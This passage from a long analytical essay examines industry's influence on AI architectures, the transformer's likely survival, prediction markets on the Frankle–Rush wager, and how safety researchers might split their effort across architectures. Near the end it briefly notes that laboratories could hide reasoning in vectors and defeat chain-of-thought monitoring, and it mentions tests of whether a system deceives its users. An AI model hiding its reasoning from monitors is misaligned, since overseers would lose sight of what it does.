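| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The paper's headline figures are less reliable than these medians. Gnewuch and Ruas write that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The index was 570 for industry-funded papers, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each, and 893 for papers with other funding. An industry-funded paper therefore needed far fewer citations to count as high-impact. Gnewuch and Ruas also write that the type of funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation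 in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share of variation explained is the square of that, which is less than 2 percent.

The evidence that industry-funded research is insular is also modest. In industry-funded papers, the share of citations going to other industry-funded papers was only 2 percentage points above the average across the three groups, and the other two groups favoured their own work more strongly. Industry-funded papers did cite newer work, but their references were on average only about three months newer than those in unfunded papers.

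### People, computing power and large models

Companies have a much larger lead in resources than in papers. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 article in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson as showing that industry now leads basic AI research, which universities used to dominate. The three researchers tracked this change in several ways:

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
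| North American AI PhDs who took industry jobs | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time at the top of 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, the average image-recognition model from industry was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, which reposts part of a Financial Times article, quotes Ahmed as saying that many researchers he interviewed had abandoned some lines of research because they could not compete with industry. These interviews are more direct evidence of displacement than any count of papers, but they do not show how many researchers gave up work on new architectures.

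More recent figures for models show the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Yet companies produced only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, while universities produced 68.1 percent. Who leads the field therefore depends on whether one counts papers or models, and the count of models is more relevant to which architectures get built at scale.

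There are some signs of movement in the other direction. Stanford HAI reports that Google and Meta once published most of the models downloaded from Hugging Face but now account for a fairly small share. Where new PhDs go to work may also be changing. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier Stanford data showing that 70.7 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2022 and 20 percent to academia. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside summary of the latest index, says that new PhDs in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024 took jobs in academia instead. That would be an abrupt reversal, and a second-hand summary is not enough to establish it.

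### Whether companies only refine what exists

The economic models of under-investment suggest that companies will mostly improve the dominant technology. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against this. It compares conference papers from 1995 to 2020 written entirely by academics with those written entirely by company researchers. Company teams' papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely than academic teams' papers to be among the most-cited tenth five years later.

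Company papers also scored 42 percent higher on an index of disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be because company teams often propose new neural network architectures that make earlier ones obsolete. If so, companies have been changing the dominant technology as well as refining it. But researchers may also cite a company's version of an idea because it comes with working code, in which case the index partly measures the company's resources.

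In 2020, academic teams' median novelty score, which measures unusual combinations of references, was 2.8 times that of company teams. Unusual combinations are not necessarily useful, but the result fits the history of attention, which academics in Montreal introduced to machine translation and a team mostly from Google turned into the transformer. A system in which universities produce unusual ideas and companies scale the best ones could work well, provided companies notice the good ideas and academics can still afford to test them.

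Academic research may be becoming more like industry research, which would weaken this division of labour. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang found that academic and company papers on language processing grew more alike between 2000 and 2022, especially after major technological changes. They describe the influence as mutual. In Houssard (2025), *Towards Industrial Convergence*, teams that mixed academics with company researchers leaned towards industry's questions and practices, and had more success with their papers and code. Purely academic teams remained distinct and still wrote most of the literature. Academics who join mixed teams may already have shared industry's interests, so the mixed teams' leanings do not show that companies changed the academics' interests.

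### Topics are not architectures

None of these studies measures the diversity of architectures. A transformer that reads medical scans and one that recommends products belong to different topics, so research could spread across more topics while every group used the same architecture. Recurrent networks are one of the few topics in Klinger's data named after an architecture. Companies were over-represented in that topic, even though their laboratories were replacing recurrent networks with transformers by 2020, when the data end.

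The studies also cannot show whether companies influence universities or just recognise promising methods earlier. Suppose a company adopts a method in 2016 and universities adopt it in 2018. The universities may have been swayed by the company's useful software or by reviewers impressed with its success, or they may have reached the same conclusion from their own experiments. The publication data would look the same in each case. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) notes that there had been little systematic assessment of whether companies' commercial aims limit AI research.

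Klinger and colleagues propose tracking whether researchers change topics after moving from universities to companies, and whether organisations change topics after they begin working with companies. This would help, although people who move may already have been planning to change direction. A more convincing test would use an event the researchers did not choose, such as a company releasing fast kernels for one of two similar designs. If use of that design then grew much faster among outsiders, with no new evidence that it was better, the kernels would be the likely cause.

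Publications are also becoming a poorer record of what companies build. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. An architecture that a company uses but never describes does not appear in these counts.

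## Forecasting which architectures will reach advanced AI

Publication data describe finished research, but a forecaster wants to know which architectures laboratories will be training when advanced AI arrives. That depends heavily on the arrival date. Few people expect another architecture to take over within months, but a forecast for 2050 has to allow for 24 years of new ideas.

### How long an incumbent survives

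Suppose the incumbent always faces the same risk of displacement, at a rate of h per year. The probability that it is still the incumbent after t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

With an invented rate of 10 percent a year (h = 0.1), the transformer survives three years with probability 74 percent, ten years with 37 percent and 24 years with 9 percent. (The formula spreads the risk continuously over each year, so these figures are slightly higher than repeated multiplication by 0.9 would give.)

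Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It cites *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, as the most detailed public case for AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

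Two people who agree completely about architectures could therefore still make opposite forecasts because they expect AGI at different times. With h = 0.1, someone who expects AGI at the end of 2029 should give the transformer about a 75% chance of still being the incumbent then, while someone who expects it in 2050 should give it about 9%.

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define advanced AI differently. The AI Futures scenario depends on automating AI research, which is mostly coding and experiments. FRI asked about systems that outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much harder standard. Both forecasts about architecture could be right if a transformer automates AI research in 2029 and a different architecture meets FRI's definition later.

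A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive should average the formula's results for the possible dates, because using only the middle date gives a different answer. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in 24, the transformer's chance is the average of 74 and 9 percent, or about 42 percent. The formula gives only 26 percent for the midpoint of 13.5 years.

### The rate and the definition

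Nobody knows the right value of h. Symbolic AI led for about two decades, while recurrent networks with attention led machine translation for about three years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, instead uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The probability of surviving another t years is usually written as T / (T + t). By this formula, the transformer, which is nine years old, has a 25 percent chance of losing its place within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine.

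The age in the formula depends on what counts as the same architecture. The post dates modern deep learning to 2010 and neural networks to the 1950s. The table below uses 1958, the year of the perceptron paper, as the start of neural networks.

| Assumption | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 5% a year | 86% | 61% | 30% |
| Constant rate of 10% a year | 74% | 37% | 9% |
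| Constant rate of 20% a year | 55% | 14% | 1% |
| Lindy's law, transformers | 75% | 47% | 27% |
| Lindy's law, deep learning | 84% | 62% | 40% |
| Lindy's law, neural networks | 96% | 87% | 74% |

The choice of assumption matters fairly little if AGI arrives in three years, but it matters more than anything else if AGI arrives in 24 years, and studying today's rival architectures would not settle that choice. A narrower definition than any in the table gives a very different result even now, because several of the largest open-weight models no longer use full attention in every layer.

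The risk that a new architecture will displace large language models probably depends on whether scaling keeps working. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that frontier laboratories will not risk adopting a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If scaling stops working, the post predicts, they will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, then continue from where they left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but the post expects the next delay to be shorter because the computing power already exists.

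That seems right for a design that fits into existing models, as Moonshot's linear attention did. It is too optimistic for a design that also needs new data and a new training method, because having a data centre does not provide either. A long period without displacement is therefore only weak evidence that the transformer will remain dominant, since the risk of displacement could rise sharply in the year that scaling yields less than expected.

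The survival model also assumes that the date of AGI is unrelated to whether the incumbent architecture survives. If transformers cannot reach AGI, the first AGI will use a successor architecture, whatever the date. The survival figures are therefore upper limits for anyone who takes this possibility seriously. The possibility also makes the dates less reliable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody can say how much energy, computing power or data the new paradigm would need.

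### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known public bet on this subject ends on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on that date. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against him.

Rush was interested in S4, an early state-space model by Albert Gu, who later co-wrote Mamba. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important in their core structure had. Yet in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he said he expected to lose the wager. Training a very large model requires planning years ahead and securing computing power in advance, so he thought laboratories would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also said the feedback between chips and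 architectures might keep the transformer dominant. He described the wager as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

The evidence so far favours Frankle. In late 2025, Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that transformers were still the state of the art for text and code, and he counted closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 among them. For the closed models this is partly inference, since their makers publish so little. In 2026 the largest open hybrid was Moonshot's K3, which Moonshot itself said trailed the best closed models. OpenAI's Astra apparently repeats some of its layers, but a looped transformer is still similar to a standard one.

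Rush's best remaining chance of winning the wager depends on how the word "like" is interpreted. According to a trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a betting market on the wager, Rush accepts that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, but the answer leaves their status mostly unclear. In the podcast, Rush was unsure how he and Frankle would classify a diffusion model built from transformer blocks.

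If a hybrid took the lead, it would probably still contain some attention. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined where each kind of model predicts text better. According to a summary by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), its Olmo Hybrid model does best on words that carry meaning and on words that require keeping track of events, such as which person a pronoun refers to. Its advantage over the transformer almost disappears when the text repeats an earlier phrase word for word, because attention can look the phrase up. Developers who want a model to do both well therefore have a reason to keep a few attention layers, and Frankle could reasonably call such a model transformer-like.

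### Prediction markets

Manifold and Metaculus both have a question on the wager, and their forecasts differ widely. Manifold's users bet play money, while Metaculus' users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, the probability that transformers would win rose from 56 percent in August 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. In Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), it rose from 72 percent in October 2024 to 90 percent by February 2025 and 98 percent in autumn 2025. Some of the difference may reflect doubts about how to count hybrids. Only 19 people had answered on Metaculus, and neither figure deserves much weight.

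Definitions vary even more between questions. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, an architecture counted as new only if it differed from the transformer as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. Traders gave transformers 68 percent under this generous definition a year before the deadline. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave 85 percent to a similar proposition about the end of 2025, in Barnett's question *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language*. According to Raschka, transformers still led in late 2025, so both groups somewhat underestimated them, though one event is weak evidence about either group's judgement.

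Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule, which requires attention to account for more than half of the parameters used to move information between positions. Linear attention counts, but state-space layers such as Mamba do not. K3 would therefore qualify easily, while a model with Mamba in three quarters of its layers would fail. Since linear attention and Mamba perform nearly the same calculation, a forecast under this rule depends partly on what inventors will call their layers.

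Other questions use different dates or broader categories. On Manifold, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers images and time series as well as language. For *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, also on Manifold, the question's creator decides which model is best. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, has the broadest category.

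| Proposition | Site | Probability | Forecasters | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-like models lead on 1 January 2027 | Manifold | 64% | 129 | 19 April 2026 |
| The same | Metaculus | 98% | 19 | Autumn 2025 |
| Transformers still lead in language at the start of 2026 | Manifold | 97% | 70 | 14 December 2025 |
| Best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | Manifold | 63% | 10 | 29 October 2025 |
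| Transformers lose their dominance before 2028 | Manifold | 15% | 6 | 19 April 2026 |
| First AGI is a transformer | Manifold | 44% | Not shown | 23 February 2026 |
| First AGI is based on deep learning | Barnett, Metaculus | 95% | 267 | About October 2024 |

The survival formula can turn such a probability back into a yearly rate. A 15 percent chance of losing dominance over the 1.7 years to the end of 2027 gives h = −ln(0.85) / 1.7, or about 0.10. This happens to match the invented rate used above, but the new estimate is based on the bets of six people.

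In April 2026, traders on another Manifold market put the chance of a genuinely new architecture, excluding mixtures of experts, reaching the frontier by the end of the year at 27 percent. Over about eight months, that implies a rate of roughly 0.45 per year. The two rates are compatible because a new design can reach the frontier without displacing the old one, but a forecaster who confused the two events would get the rate wrong by a factor of more than four.

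Sarma and colleagues point out that long-running AGI markets tie up traders' money for years, and that any definition precise enough to settle a bet is probably easier to meet than most people's idea of AGI. They also suspect that the participants are an unusual group. At h = 0.1, the 44 percent for a transformer would correspond to AGI about eight years later, close to the Metaculus median of 2033 that they report. Traders may have reached 44 percent another way, for example by expecting AGI sooner and doubting that transformers can get there.

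### What experts say about current methods

In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, most of them academics. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the forecasts of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies need investors to believe in scaling.

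The survey asked about all current AI approaches, though people often read its results as a rejection of language models. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because they think AGI needs continual learning or better memory, and still expect laboratories to add these to a transformer. The survey also predates the coding agents of 2026, so some respondents might answer differently now.

Leaders of the field disagree about how much must change to reach AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and LeCun said language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence. Hassabis has elsewhere suggested that one or two more breakthroughs may be enough and that large foundation models will be a key part of the result. His opinion deserves more weight than most because his company sells such models and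 would benefit from saying they are enough.

Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* separates these positions. In May 2026, traders gave a 7 percent chance to transformers being enough, 50 percent to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5 percent to a different kind of large foundation model and 38 percent to a paradigm shift. Only nine people had traded, but the options are better than those in most surveys. Much of today's engineering would still be useful under the first two outcomes, which total 57 percent.

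Experts have a poor record on this kind of question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, uploaded in 2025, reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, when AlexNet was changing image recognition. Respondents could choose any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, and neural networks came fourth with 40 percent, just ahead of faster hardware. Answers also differed by group. Among respondents at AGI conferences, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, while no one in a group of the most-cited AI researchers did.

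### Signs that a laboratory will scale a design

Forecasters can do better over a year or two by watching what laboratories do. The cases in this history suggest how much five kinds of evidence are worth:

| Signal | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public kernels | Weak | Students wrote faster kernels for capsule networks, and AI systems now make this work cheap |
| Hiring specialists | Weak to moderate | Companies hire people to keep options open; Meta employed LeCun's group for years without a frontier-scale JEPA run |
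| A disclosed large run | Strong evidence that the design can work, weaker that it will last | MiniMax trained a 456-billion-parameter hybrid, then went back to full attention |
| Support in new chips | Strong but late | Chips take years to develop, so large customers must already want the feature |
| Large-scale use by a second laboratory | Strongest | The second laboratory has no invention of its own to promote and bears the cost if the design fails |

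Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories scale one in 20 promising designs within three years. If 80 percent of the designs that are scaled have public kernels beforehand, and 20 percent of the rest do too, then seeing public kernels raises the probability that a design will be scaled from 5 to about 17 percent. If a second laboratory adopts early 60 percent of the designs that are later scaled, and only 3 percent of the rest, then seeing such an adoption raises the probability from 5 to about 51 percent. A forecaster should not multiply the two effects, since the free kernels may be why the second laboratory adopted the design.

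How much of the design the second laboratory adopts also matters. Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that the Trinity model uses gating similar to that in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but without the Gated DeltaNet layers. Trinity is therefore good evidence for the gating but almost none for linear attention. Z.ai's use of Moonshot's KDA layers was much stronger evidence for linear attention, although Z.ai left them out of its largest model.

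These signals give little warning. Moonshot announced K3 nine months after its paper on Kimi Linear, and outsiders learned about Astra's loops from a news report the same week OpenAI began releasing the model. For closed laboratories, hiring and chip orders may be the only advance signals, and chip orders rarely identify an architecture.

### Whether automated research makes switching easier

AI systems now do part of AI research, which could make displacement of the current paradigm faster or slower. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that they will speed up the search for a new paradigm. Mabrok discusses how AI could help explore neglected frameworks but might also strengthen lock-in, because the systems doing the exploring come from the existing paradigm.

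Faster research improves the incumbent too. Say the incumbent becomes g times as efficient every year, and switching to a rival takes T years. If none of the improvements carry over, the rival has to start out better by a factor of

g^T

just to draw level by the time it is ready. If g is 2 and switching takes 18 months, the factor is about 2.8. Now let automated research double the pace, so that g is 4. If it also cuts the switching time to three months, the factor falls to 1.4 and challengers have a much better chance. If it cuts the switching time only to a year, the factor rises to 4 and the incumbent is safer than before.

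The answer therefore depends on which steps take the most time. AI systems can already write most standard kernels, and an early version of K3 optimised many of its own. AI systems could also tune a neglected design properly, which researchers never did for large LSTMs. But they cannot make a large training run much shorter without more or faster chips, and they cannot quickly collect new kinds of training data from robots or cameras.

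Existing tools also bias automated research towards transformers. In the KernelGenBench tests, the AI agent did much worse on specialised operations than on standard ones. An automated researcher's training data includes thousands of papers on improving transformers and very few on training other architectures at scale. If a lab rewards it for raising the next model's scores, it has the same incentive as a human researcher to choose small, reliable refinements.

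Automating AI research will probably make it easier to switch to designs that fit into existing models. Its effect on designs that differ more from existing models is unclear, and depends mainly on whether laboratories set aside computing power for them. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track how much of their research AI systems carry out. It would also help to know how much of that automated research is on architectures other than the incumbent.

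### Which architectures safety researchers should study

*Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the main case for studying systems like present ones. Christiano argued that people might build AGI with existing techniques and no new insight into how intelligence works. If so, AGI could arrive soon, and early work would be especially valuable because there would be little time to prepare. Researchers could also test their ideas on real systems instead of guessing what future ones will be like. The position was bold in 2016 but looks much stronger now that language models do a large share of commercial programming.

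The survival model gives a rough way to divide safety researchers among architectures. Suppose that safety work on an architecture is useful only if that architecture reaches AGI, that the stakes are the same for every architecture, and that each doubling of the number of researchers on an architecture adds the same amount of value. The best share of researchers for each architecture then equals its probability of reaching AGI. Someone who gives the transformer a 74 percent chance would assign it 74 of every 100 researchers and divide the other 26 among its rivals.

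A person who expects AGI in 2050 should not apply the 9 percent in the same way. Most of the work on a 2050 architecture can wait until someone invents it, but work to prepare for AGI in 2029 has to happen now. Someone unsure when AGI will arrive therefore has more reason to work on present systems than the probabilities alone suggest.

Unlikely designs are also worth studying because so few people study them. Steven Byrnes's analysis of LeCun's proposal is valuable partly because hardly anyone else had examined how the proposal's cost module could go wrong. Finding a basic flaw in a design is also less disruptive before a laboratory has built products on it. But careful study of an obscure architecture may help someone make it work, so researchers need to think about what they publish.

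Much safety work does not depend on a single architecture. *From AGI to ASI* calls for a foundational understanding of advanced AI that holds across paradigms. Under Lindy's law, a method that works on any deep network has a 40 percent chance of still applying in 24 years, compared with 27 percent for one that works only on transformers. Tests of what a system does, such as whether it deceives its users, should remain useful for even longer. Reading a model's chain of thought could become useless much sooner, because a laboratory can move reasoning into hidden vectors while still using a transformer.

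In a 2019 online discussion, safety researchers looked for choices in AI research that a small group could have changed and that would last for decades. They found only weak examples. One was the use of Python instead of a language that catches more mistakes before a program runs. Another was the habit of writing a system's reward function by hand instead of having the system use people's feedback to learn what they want. Laboratories have since made human feedback a standard part of training chatbots, so that habit was not locked in. One participant thought that AI research would have arrived at deep learning anyway, but that safety research could easily have developed around different ideas because it gets so little clear feedback on which ideas are right.

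### Public funding for alternatives

Governments could pay for tests that laboratories have too little reason to run. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, a run on the incumbent was worth 100, and a successful challenger was worth 200 to the laboratory that tried it and a further 100 to each of the ten on its next model. If the challenger succeeds with probability p, the trial benefits the laboratory that runs it when

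200p + 100p > 100,

so p has to be above one third. It benefits the field as a whole when

200p + 1,000p > 100,

so p only has to be above one twelfth. A subsidy is useful between these two values. At the one in four chance used earlier, a payment of just over 25 would persuade a laboratory to run a trial worth 200 to the field, provided it had to publish the results.

A funder may not be able to tell a one in four chance from a one in 20 chance, at which the trial would lose money even for the field. Mabrok notes that grant agencies judge proposals partly on preliminary results and feasibility, which established methods can show much more easily. Governments have also created lock-in, for example when naval spending favoured light-water reactors.

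The history of AI offers mixed evidence on whether funding can sustain a research approach. Heavy American and Japanese spending in the 1980s failed to prevent the decline of symbolic AI, whereas modest Canadian funding from 2004 helped keep neural network research going. The Canadian programme is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. It also cost far less than a large training run does now.

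Public funding is most likely to help where private incentives are weakest and mistakes cost little. Funders could sensibly start with medium-sized comparisons between architectures, giving each one equally well-optimized kernels and publishing the failures. These comparisons would cost a small fraction of a frontier training run, and laboratories could then decide whether to finance the next step. Funders could also require each project to measure how easily people can oversee the new design, which a company racing to release a product may leave until later.
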